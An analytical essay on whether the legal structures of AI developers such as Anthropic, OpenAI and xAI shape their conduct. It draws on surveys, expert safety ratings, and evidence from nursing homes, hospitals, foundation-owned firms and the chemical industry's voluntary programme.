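The trust's role in the change is unclear. The trustees had a right to be consulted, so they could have objected, and they could have used their power over board seats to back up an objection. No trustee is known to have objected in public. They may have agreed with the company's reasoning, argued against it privately and lost, or obtained concessions that outsiders cannot identify. Even a fully independent trust might have approved the change, because the company's argument was about public safety as well as profit.

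### Anthropic refuses the Defense Department

In the same month, Anthropic kept to another set of limits at considerable commercial risk by refusing to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to both the department and military contractors.

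Anthropic's PBC form allowed this refusal but did not require it. The founders did not yet have their special voting share, so it cannot explain the decision. The board could have overruled or dismissed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but did neither.

Goldblatt, a legal scholar at UCLA, argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the leaders' convictions made the difference. The paper compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which had more elaborate controls after its 2025 restructuring but "did not visibly resist" the government's demands. Anthropic had fewer structural controls but a leader willing to risk the company, and it resisted.

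Part of Goldblatt's explanation is that OpenAI's controls respond to the wrong events. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, but a new government contract for an existing model may involve no release. Commercial pressure that builds up over years may never lead to a formal decision. Goldblatt adds that no company, whatever its legal form, can hold out indefinitely against a government determined to compel it. In that case, a better-designed committee would not have been enough.

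The comparison shows that an elaborate structure does not guarantee resistance. It is weaker evidence that conviction explains the difference, because the two companies also differ in their customers, finances and relations with the government. OpenAI may have objected privately, a possibility Goldblatt allows for by writing "visibly". Anthropic may have expected its refusal to help it keep staff and customers who disliked the department's terms.

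The financial risk also looks smaller in hindsight. Goldblatt calls it existential, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Its leaders could not have known this in February, so they deserve some credit for accepting the risk. But we cannot tell from the outcome whether they would have held out if the company had been about to fail.

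Anthropic had the same legal form and the same chief executive that month when it gave up the promise to pause and when it refused the department. So neither the legal form nor the chief executive can by itself explain why the company kept one limit and dropped the other.

A defender of Goldblatt could reply that Amodei and his colleagues believed strongly in limits on surveillance and weapons but no longer believed in pausing alone. That may be true, and it fits the founders' long-held view that Anthropic must stay among the leaders to influence safety. But if outsiders infer the leaders' convictions from what the company did, those convictions will appear to explain whatever it did. To test the claim, someone would need to record what the leaders believed before the pressure came and then see whether they acted on it.

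Anthropic lost a customer when it refused, whereas a pause could have dropped it from the leading developers. A company that thinks it must stay among them to do any good could treat those losses very differently under almost any legal form.

### Whether the structures predicted conduct

| Case | What the formal rules allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The board could dismiss Altman for good | He returned within five days |
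| DeepMind, 2015–2021 | Google could refuse independence | It refused |
| xAI, 2024 | Shareholders could end the benefit status | The company gave it up |
| Anthropic's pause, 2026 | The board could keep or drop the promise | It dropped the unilateral promise |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department, 2026 | The company could accept or refuse the terms | It refused |

Formal power was a good guide to events at DeepMind. Google had the legal right to decide and supplied the money, so DeepMind could not make Google's decision unworkable. xAI is a similar case if Musk wanted the change, because no one outside the company could block it. At OpenAI, the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but depended on other people's labour and computing power, and their decision was reversed. The rules at Anthropic left both decisions open, so knowing the rules would not have helped an outsider predict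 either one.

This pattern would worry anyone relying on disinterested overseers, who usually have no staff of their own. The overseers' legal powers may work well against a shareholder who wants a vote, but less well against employees who can leave or a supplier who can help them leave. However, only the OpenAI case involved overseers openly using their main power. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's trust or the current OpenAI Foundation would do better, but their members can learn from the mistakes of 2023.

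Goldblatt argues more modestly that structure can make failures visible and ensure they have consequences, even when it cannot prevent them. OpenAI's history supports this. Because the nonprofit's board had the right to dismiss Altman, the dispute took place in public, and the episode later became evidence in court. xAI, by contrast, dropped a less demanding corporate form without having to explain why.

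### The cases nobody hears about

Five cases are too few to show whether legal form affects conduct, especially when people remember them because something dramatic happened. The companies also differ in size, leadership, funding and dates, and almost any of these could explain why they behaved differently. The cases also affected one another, since everyone who negotiated over control after 2023 knew what had happened to OpenAI's board.

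The way the cases came to light creates another problem. Suppose that over several years a developer plans 100 launches that its overseers should stop. The overseers hear about only 20 and object to all 20. Managers back down on 18 of them after private conversations. The other two disputes become public, and the overseers lose both.

The overseers' apparent success rate depends on which cases an outsider can count. A newspaper reader would conclude that they fail every time, while someone who could see every objection would find that they succeed 90% of the time. Their success rate across all the launches they should have stopped is 18%.

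A governance structure could prevent harm and leave very little trace. A safety committee might ask for another month of testing, and managers might announce a later release date without mentioning the request. Managers who expect an objection might not propose the launch at all. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust could both have prevented harm in these ways, but their supporters cannot claim credit for undocumented successes.

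Outsiders can also miss failures that cause no public dispute at the time. OpenAI's directors complained that Altman had not properly told them about the release of ChatGPT, one of the most important launches in the company's history, yet there was no public dispute when it happened. Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits paid by Musk's side, testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that the allegation was true, which the jury never decided.

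Outsiders know about these complaints largely because of Musk's lawsuit. To count the cases that did not reach court, a researcher would need board minutes, requests for delays and records of what managers told the overseers before each launch, including the launches where nothing went wrong.

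## Surveys, experiments and expert ratings: how outsiders read the structures

People can reward an AI developer's unusual legal form with their trust, money or labour only if they know about it and think it matters. No published survey appears to have asked the public which developers have such a form, but researchers have asked whom people would trust to run powerful AI and what makes them trust the companies that build it.

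### Whom Americans would trust to run AI

The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted their answers to match the population. On a ten-point scale of importance, 78% of respondents gave a 6 or more to having a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, and 48% gave it a 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*).

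The survey also asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships rather than private firms, the US government, or another option.

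Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people who distrusted every option would have ticked it too. This matters to a developer that hopes its legal form will win people over, because undecided people are probably easier to persuade than people who have rejected every kind of operator.

People who cared more about oversight were less inclined to trust companies. For each extra point of importance they gave oversight, the odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" fell by about 9%, while the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, income and views on competition with China. The associations do not show that worrying about oversight makes people distrust companies.

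The survey provides little evidence about how legal form affects trust. The question on oversight mentioned a nonprofit as an example of a responsible overseer, but the list of operators did not include one. Respondents who would trust a company controlled by a charity more than an ordinary company could not say so, because OpenAI and Meta would both have counted as private firms.

Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a separate American survey that covered nonprofits, though again as overseers. Respondents trusted independent experts and nonprofits most to ensure that AI has guardrails, ahead of technology companies, federal agencies and elected officials. Fathom is itself a nonprofit that works on AI governance, so it has an interest in this result. OpenAI's Foundation might benefit from this trust, but it owns a quarter of the company it oversees, and respondents were probably thinking of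 organisations without such a stake.

### What makes people trust an AI company

The closest experiment used descriptions of companies' behaviour. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, recruited 600 people in Singapore through Telegram groups in February 2024. Each participant graded 40 short descriptions of imaginary AI companies, the first 13 for practice. Five characteristics varied at random across the descriptions, each with three levels.

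| Characteristic | Worst description | Best-rated description | Increase in grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains nothing about how its AI works | Explains it fully | 1.82 |
| Benevolence | Does not envision its technology's benefits for society, and ignores customers' feedback | Envisions the benefits and uses the feedback | 1.52 |
| Standards | Follows its own | Follows international ones | 0.62 |
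| Data | Trains on a little public data | Trains on a lot of public data | 0.43 |
| Reliability | Copes with standard situations | Also copes with many complex ones | 0.14 |

By these estimates, a company with the worst description on every count would get a grade of about 2.9, and one with the best would get about 7.4. Transparency and benevolence account for roughly three-quarters of the difference.

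The result for standards is the most relevant to self-regulation. Participants gave higher grades to companies that followed outside rules than to those that followed their own, and they graded companies following national standards almost as highly as those following international ones. A legal form falls somewhere between outside rules and a company's own, since the state writes the rules for PBCs but the company chooses to become one and decides how to measure its progress.

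Prissé and colleagues told participants as a fact that a company used its customers' feedback, so the experiment measured how much people reward good intentions once they are sure of them. In real life people have to work out whether a company is benevolent, and a legal form is supposed to help them do so. The experiment did not test this harder step, so the high value participants put on benevolence does not show that they would trust a PBC. Participants also risked nothing by giving a high grade, and the sample probably had a higher share of students than the general population.

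Full transparency and benevolence together raised the grade by more than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that people do look for supporting evidence. Prissé and colleagues infer that people trust what a company says about itself when its actions support it. If so, people might have more confidence in Anthropic if it published its trust agreement than if it advertised that it has a trust.

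Another experiment concerns who provides an AI service. Researchers registered a plan to survey about 5,000 American adults between January and April 2026. Interested respondents would choose between AI assistants that differ in price, ability and usage limits. Half would see only ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The other half would also see a public assistant, described either as provided by a federal agency or as sponsored by the agency and powered by OpenAI and Google. No results appear to be public yet.

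A preference for ChatGPT over Gemini would not show support for nonprofit control. People may prefer ChatGPT because they know it better, and the planned descriptions don't mention that a nonprofit controls OpenAI. The public assistant will provide better evidence, because the researchers randomly vary the description of its provider. But a government agency differs from a private nonprofit in many ways, including who funds it and who can dismiss its managers.

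### The nonprofit label outside AI

Experiments with other products suggest that a nonprofit label can make a seller seem warmer but less competent. The marketing researchers Jennifer Aaker, Kathleen Vohs and Cassie Mogilner reported this pattern in three experiments in 2010. People were also less willing to buy from the nonprofits, but that reluctance disappeared when the researchers added a subtle cue that the nonprofit was credible.

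An AI developer needs people to trust both its motives and its ability, since a well-meaning company that cannot secure its models is dangerous. A public-spirited label might reassure people about a new developer's motives while making them doubt its ability. OpenAI and Anthropic are less exposed to that doubt because millions of people have already used their products. They may be able to seem well-meaning without seeming less capable, which would make a public-spirited structure attractive to an insincere developer too.

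Findings about the B Corp logo would be harder to apply to PBCs. B Corp certification is private and comes from the nonprofit B Lab, which assesses a company's social and environmental practices, and a PBC does not need it. Shoppers may trust the logo because somebody checked the company, but nobody has to check a PBC before it adopts the name. People could easily confuse the two, and a developer could benefit from the confusion without intending to.

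### An experiment on legal form

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied an AI developer's legal form. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by describing an imaginary developer to 4,000 adults and randomly varying two facts. The first would be whether the developer is an ordinary corporation, a public benefit corporation, a company controlled by a nonprofit, or a company whose board is elected by a trust. The second would be whether it delays the launch of a new model or goes ahead after its safety staff warn about the model.

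With 1,000 people per legal form, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in trust, about one-eighth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). They could also directly compare how much the legal form and the company's actions each affect trust.

Combining the two facts would be especially useful because it would show whether people judge a risky launch differently when the developer is a PBC. If they forgive it more readily, the label protects the company from the consequences of its conduct, as critics who call such forms ethics-washing fear. If they judge the PBC more harshly than an ordinary company, the form exposes it to a penalty for breaking its word, which makes the form a better commitment. Detecting this kind of difference takes more people, and with 4,000 participants it would have to be about a quarter of a standard deviation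 to be detected.

Half the participants should also learn how a company's owners could undo its legal structure. If participants trust a PBC equally whether or not they know that its shareholders can end that status by majority vote, they are responding to the name rather than to how firmly the structure constrains the company.

Researchers would need to measure behavior as well as trust ratings, because people can say they trust a company without acting on it. They could offer participants a real choice between paid subscriptions, or show two groups of machine-learning students different job advertisements and count the applications. To detect a rise in applications from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,100 students in each group. They would also need a separate survey that asks people, without prompting, which corporate form each real developer has, because an experiment makes every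 participant read about the form, while most customers may never have heard of it.

### How the AI Safety Index scores structure

Expert raters consider legal form, but it is a small part of their grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses nine developers using 37 indicators in six areas. One indicator, "Company Structure & Mandate", covers whether a developer's legal form, ownership and directors' duties let it put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure. It is one of four indicators in the governance area, and the other three concern whistleblowing.

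The institute's staff compile the evidence on each indicator, and seven outside experts use it to give each company a letter grade in each of six areas. There is no separate grade for structure, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six results to get an overall score.

If a reviewer gave all four governance indicators equal weight, structure would make up one-twenty-fourth of the overall score. Raising the structure grade from an F to an A would add about 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66 and led OpenAI by 0.38.

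| Developer | Structure in the evidence shown to reviewers | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | For-profit | 5.6 | C− |
| Meta | For-profit | 4.7 | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit | 0.5 | D− |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation, bought by SpaceX | 1.0 | F |
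| Mistral | For-profit | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | For-profit | 0.0 | F |

The two developers with unusual structures have the best grades, but their structures may explain little of that. Six developers appear in the evidence simply as for-profit companies, and their grades range from C− to F, so something other than legal form must explain the differences among them. OpenAI, which has a nonprofit, is only one grade step above Google DeepMind.

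Anthropic's lead is harder to explain. Its whistleblowing policy scored about the same as those of OpenAI and Google, so its higher grade might be due to the trust. But reviewers complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not followed their whistleblowing policies, and that alone could explain the gap. The published comments on governance cover whistleblowing but not structure, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

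The indicator also rests on a questionable view of company law. The Future of Life Institute told reviewers that managers of ordinary for-profit companies may have a legal duty to put shareholders' returns first, and that PBC status creates binding constraints that can override financial pressure. But Delaware law gives directors of both kinds of company wide discretion over safety, so a reviewer who relied on this explanation would give a developer too much credit for becoming a PBC.

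The evidence given to reviewers barely covers founder control. The evidence on Meta's structure is just the words "For-profit company", which leaves out Mark Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes. Reviewers received the evidence on June 3, 2026, three months before Anthropic asked shareholders to approve special voting rights for its founders, so Anthropic's B grade applies to an earlier structure.

### When raters miss a change

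Like the management professor Marquis, the Future of Life Institute missed xAI's change of legal form. In the evidence for its summer 2025 index, the institute still listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation. It added that Nevada, unlike Delaware, lets the state attorney general sue a company that departs from its public benefit. Reviewers therefore read about a safeguard that no longer applied to xAI.

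The institute corrected the entry in its next edition. Its researchers' mistake was partly excusable, because the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation, most recently in May 2025. Nevada's records showed the company's correct status, but a rater who relied on its court statements would have got it wrong.

The error affected one line in a long document and may not have changed xAI's grade. But it tests the claim that a legal form informs outsiders. If professional raters of AI developers can miss a conversion for a year, customers and job applicants are unlikely to notice one sooner. Raters could avoid the problem by checking every developer's registration and charter before each edition and recording the date of each check.

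### What the experts say about conduct

The Index covers broken promises in more depth than legal forms. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally near dangerous thresholds. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual structures, but all four face much the same competition, which seems to have mattered more here than their legal differences.

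Criticism of Anthropic in November 2026 also focused on its conduct. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They say it warns about AI that improves itself and might escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

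The statement does not mention the PBC form, the trust or the founders' share. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the company's branding and its behaviour. This implies that a legal form deserves no credit if the company behaves recklessly, though signatories could also believe the form is good and the company would be worse without it.

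More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include Oliver Hart, one of the two economists behind the theory of amoral drift, several prominent law professors, a co-founder of xAI, and people who want AI development to go faster. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything", according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Their agreement is striking, but they may have signed for incompatible reasons. Someone who thinks Anthropic is too reckless could endorse the same text as someone who thinks it exaggerates danger to win favourable regulation.

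Some of the signatories are also connected to the index that ranks Anthropic first. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, signed, as did David Krueger, one of the index's seven reviewers. Their signatures are consistent with the ranking, because Anthropic came first with only a C+, and the safest developer rated can still fall well short of what the raters consider safe.

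The two sets of experts disagree more clearly about lobbying. Constantin reports that the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with generally positive engagement on AI safety laws, whereas the Center for AI Safety says the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. Both could be right if Anthropic supported bills in principle and tried to remove some of their requirements. Settling the question would require comparing the amendments Anthropic requested with the bills as first written, because the company's legal form does not show how it lobbied.

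The claim that safety branding wins over investors, employees and the public is plausible, and OpenAI's early emails show that its founders expected a public-spirited image to attract recruits. But the statement does not measure the effect. Anthropic's record share offering the next day is weak evidence either way, because investors had little time to react to the criticism and many probably cared more about the company's revenue than its image.

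One critic does attack the structure itself. *What could be more topical on the EAF* complains that at least one director chosen by Anthropic's trust had no visible focus on existential risk. That is a criticism of the structure, since choosing directors is the trust's main power. The paper also complains that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do, but this is about conduct and would be just as serious if Anthropic were an ordinary corporation.

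### Doubts among staff

Employees know far more than outside raters about how a developer behaves, and some have left in protest. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026, warning about the risks. Later, as Anthropic prepared to go public, a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives".

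Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks of AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Any developer could adopt these practices under any legal form. The policy was also an awkward choice of defence, because Anthropic had removed from it the promise to pause alone.

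Resignations are hard to interpret, partly because a developer that hires many safety researchers has more of them to lose. If 2% of safety staff quit in protest each year, a company with 300 will gain six public critics, while a company with ten will usually gain none. The second company would look calmer in the news even if it were much more careless. Staff who leave are also the most dissatisfied, and those who stay may own shares that give them a reason to keep quiet.

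Departing staff could provide much better evidence about the structures if they said whether they had taken their concerns to OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees. If someone had gone to the trustees and got a launch delayed, that would show the trust can work, even if the person later resigned over something else. If departing staff had never heard of anyone taking concerns to these overseers, that would suggest the overseers are remote from the people who know most about the risks.

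## Statistical studies from other industries

There are too few AI developers to compare their legal forms statistically. Nursing homes, hospitals and chemical plants number in the thousands, and researchers have spent decades comparing nonprofit owners with for-profit ones, and companies that made voluntary promises with those that did not. Their results give a rough idea of how much legal form matters in industries where its effect can be measured, and of how regulators treat companies that offer to police themselves.

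Nearly all these studies have the same weakness, because owners choose their own legal form. If conscientious people prefer to found nonprofits, nonprofits will perform better even if the form itself changes nothing. The form would still signal good character to a job applicant who only wants to predict how an employer will behave. But this weakness is a serious problem for a legislator thinking of requiring the form, since a careless company would probably stay careless after adopting it.

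### Nursing homes and hospitals

Many nursing home residents are too frail to judge their care or move elsewhere, which makes nursing homes a good place to test Glaeser and Shleifer's theory that nonprofits have less reason to cut corners. According to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, three systematic reviews all concluded that for-profit homes gave poorer care.

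One of those reviews pooled the results of 82 studies. Nonprofit homes had 11% more staff, or better qualified staff, and 9% fewer pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying too long in one position. They also used physical restraints less and had fewer faults in government inspections, but chance could explain those two differences. Every statistically significant result favoured the nonprofits in 40 of the studies and the for-profits in three. The reviewers estimated that American residents would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran all the homes, but that figure is right only if ownership causes the whole difference.

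Price differences complicate the comparison between for-profit and nonprofit homes. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used the official quality audits of all 10,168 German homes, 41% of them for-profit. The for-profit homes did worse in five of six categories of quality, but they also charged about 10% less, so some families may have knowingly accepted lower quality for a lower price. The pattern also fits Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which customers pay nonprofits more because they expect better treatment. The German data therefore can't be used to determine whether the for-profit homes broke promises about quality or provided what customers knew they were paying for.

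Results for hospitals are more mixed. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found that 71% of nurses at American for-profit hospitals said staffing was not safe, compared with 54% at nonprofits, and 53% reported burnout, compared with 44%. The for-profit hospitals also had much higher operating margins, which is consistent with saving money on nurses. But the for-profit hospitals were less often large, rural or major teaching hospitals, and nurses' opinions of staffing do not measure what happened to patients.

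*Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that heart-attack patients died in hospital slightly less often at for-profits (6.26%) than at nonprofits (6.53%). However, a larger share of the for-profits' patients had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, so which type of hospital looks better depends on the outcome measured.

Those death rates are not adjusted for how ill the patients were to begin with, so they can differ even between equally good hospitals. Suppose two such hospitals each lose 2% of their low-risk patients and 10% of their high-risk ones. If 80% of patients at the first hospital are low-risk and only 50% at the second, the first will lose 3.6% of its patients and the second 6%.

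Something like this seems to have happened with dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* compares how often patients of nonprofit and for-profit dialysis centres were admitted to hospital, and repeats the comparison with more adjustments each time.

| Adjusted for | Hospital admissions at nonprofits, relative to for-profits | Patients |
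|---|---|---|
| Age, race, sex and time on dialysis | 4% lower | 400,040 |
| The same, plus region and how long the owner had held the centre | 2% lower | 400,040 |
| The same, plus how doctors first connected the patient to the machine | 1% lower | 290,900 |
| The same, plus whether the patient saw a kidney specialist beforehand | No difference | 252,270 |

Patients who see a specialist early tend to arrive in better condition, and a dialysis centre shouldn't get credit for that earlier care. The last comparison covers only 63% of the patients, so the missing ones may account for part of the change. Even so, a handful of adjustments removed a difference that had looked solid among 400,000 people. The AI Safety Index compares two developers that have unusual structures with seven that do not, which is too few companies to adjust for much.

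### Hospitals that changed their form

One way to avoid the problem is to follow the same organisation before and after it changes owner, so that its location and history stay the same. Such research is less common. *Changes in hospital efficiency after privatization* notes that most studies of ownership compare public and private organisations that exist side by side.

Two American studies of hospitals that became for-profit reached different conclusions about patient deaths. *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that when government and nonprofit hospitals became for-profit, more patients died in the first year or two, while staffing fell and profits rose. The harm later shrank, and the researchers saw no similar harm when for-profit hospitals converted in the other direction. *Association Between Hospital Conversions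 to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 at the others, but death rates at the converted hospitals did not worsen relative to the others.

The later study covered conversions from 2003 to 2010, when the government had begun to publish measures of hospital quality. This may have made it harder for owners to save money at patients' expense without anyone noticing. That explanation is a guess, but it would fit the theory that the nonprofit form protects people mainly when they cannot judge the quality of what they are getting.

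Hospitals do not convert at random either, since many do so because they are short of money. A conversion also often brings a new owner with its own managers and capital. A struggling hospital might have cut staff without converting, and a rich buyer might improve a failing hospital. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring changed its legal form but left the same people in charge, so hospital conversions are an imperfect guide to it.

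A before-and-after comparison can also miss harm that occurs before the conversion. In the extended version of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder who expects to convert starts cutting corners years in advance. A researcher who uses the last year before the conversion as the baseline would then measure from a level of quality that had already fallen, and would underestimate the effect.

### Companies owned by foundations

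In Denmark, nonprofit foundations control many large businesses, of which the brewer Carlsberg is the best known. These businesses resemble OpenAI more closely than nursing homes do, because they are commercial companies controlled by a nonprofit.

Hansmann, who proposed the theory of contract failure, studied 113 of these companies with the economist Steen Thomsen. Earlier research had found such companies about as profitable on average as those with ordinary investors, which is surprising because a foundation's board members don't get rich if the company does well. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) compared the foundations between 2003 and 2008. Companies earned more where "managerial distance" was greater, meaning that the foundation's board stood apart from the company's management and judged it much as an outside owner would.

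OpenAI had very little distance of this kind when its restructuring closed, because all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The Danish results suggest that a nonprofit owner need not ruin a business, so investors have less reason to fear nonprofit control than they might think. They also suggest that an owner does its job better when its directors don't sit on the board they supervise.

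But Hansmann and Thomsen measured profit, and a foundation that makes a company profitable does not necessarily make it cautious. Danish founders also tended to give foundations companies that were already successful, so those foundations started with an advantage unrelated to their legal form. Foundations whose companies collapsed long ago would not appear in data from 2003.

If foundation control costs a business so little, it is also a weaker signal of the founder's intentions.

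### Public benefit corporations and their investors

Research on PBCs is newer, and much of it is about finance. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) used Delaware's official list of PBCs to look for every one that had received early-stage investment from 2013 to 2019. They found 295 companies, which had raised over $2.5 billion. The 707 funding rounds they counted were about 1.4% of all venture investments in that period.

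Most of the money came from conventional investors. The firms in the largest rounds included Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, and nine of the top ten firms, ranked by the size of the rounds they joined, were ordinary profit-seeking investors. The duty of a PBC's directors to balance profit with other interests does not seem to have deterred them, perhaps because shareholders still elect the board.

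PBCs did raise less in each round, however, and the gap was widest at the later stages.

| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other startups |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

Dorff and colleagues still found that PBCs raised smaller rounds after controlling for the company's age, its industry, the year and the stage. If investors invest less because of the legal form, then the form has a cost, and adopting it is some evidence of sincerity. But founders who choose to become PBCs may also run businesses that need less capital or grow more slowly, and the study cannot separate these explanations. The comparison group also consisted of startups whose backers had funded at least one PBC, so the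 data exclude investors who refuse to fund PBCs, and the form's true cost could be higher.

However, PBCs that sold to consumers raised about $5.8 million per deal on average, compared with about $3 million for other PBCs. A virtuous label is most useful to a company that sells shoes or insurance to the public, so investors may have been paying for the label. They may equally have thought that customers would reward real virtue. Dorff and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether PBCs are "purpose washing", meaning that they claim a social purpose for publicity while pursuing profit as usual.

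To learn whether being a public benefit corporation (PBC) affects how a company behaves, researchers would have to compare PBCs with ordinary companies. In 2021, Dorff and colleagues knew of no study that had done so. The reports PBCs must produce are not much help, because companies choose their own measures. Dorff and colleagues also found that state officials had shown little interest in enforcing the reporting rules.

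Legal scholars who have studied the form since then remain doubtful. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) concludes that the default rules weaken the form as a commitment. In a later book about PBCs, Dorff calls the statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". In *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, Joo (2026) agrees but is more pessimistic than Dorff, concluding that the statutes at best help companies that already wanted to behave well.

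The online marketplace Etsy shows how a commitment can lapse when business is bad. It went public in 2015 with B Corp certification, which required it to become a PBC by the end of 2017. After a campaign by activist shareholders, Etsy gave up the certification, saying that conversion was complicated and untested for a listed company. Dorff and colleagues call this a cautionary tale. Anthropic never faced that problem because it adopted the PBC form while it was private.

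### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

An AI developer's legal form is a voluntary promise about its future conduct. The best-studied such promise is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry launched in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and people who did not live near a plant barely distinguished between chemical companies.

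The Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check the report. The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Delaware's reporting rule for PBCs works in much the same way.

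King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

The companies that joined polluted more than the average for their branch, and they did not improve faster than non-members afterwards. In the simpler analysis they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of the normal variation between companies from year to year. After 1990, non-members increased their annual reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2.

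King and Lenox then ran a stricter test, looking only at companies that joined or left during the study period and comparing each company's record as a member with its record as a non-member. The estimate still pointed towards slower improvement, but it was no longer statistically significant. Few companies switched, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Taken together, the two tests showed no sign that membership helped and only weak signs that it did harm.

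They suggest the programme may have acted as a "smoke screen". When every member displays the same badge, neighbours and journalists find it harder to pick out the worst polluters, who then face less pressure. A more innocent explanation is that members were more honest about their emissions at the start and so appeared dirtier than they were.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, goes further in accounting for companies' choice to join. It covers 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. It uses events that push a company into the programme without directly affecting the plant under study. For example, if Dow Chemical faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the whole company may become more likely to join, even though nobody in Louisiana has complained about its plant there. Researchers can then see whether the Louisiana plant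 gets cleaner. The method fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, and the paper includes tests for this.

On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%. The average plant was cutting such pollution by about 6% a year, so that increase offset roughly a year of reductions.

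In the raw figures, by contrast, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The association could have advertised those numbers truthfully, and a busy legislator might well have found them convincing. But members differed from other companies in many ways, and federal law required some of their plants to install cleaner equipment regardless of membership. An AI developer with an unusual structure could likewise point to a good safety record that owes more to its staff, its customers or the law than to the structure.

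Some voluntary programmes succeed. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees studied the institute in detail and judged it highly successful. The institute dealt with few companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

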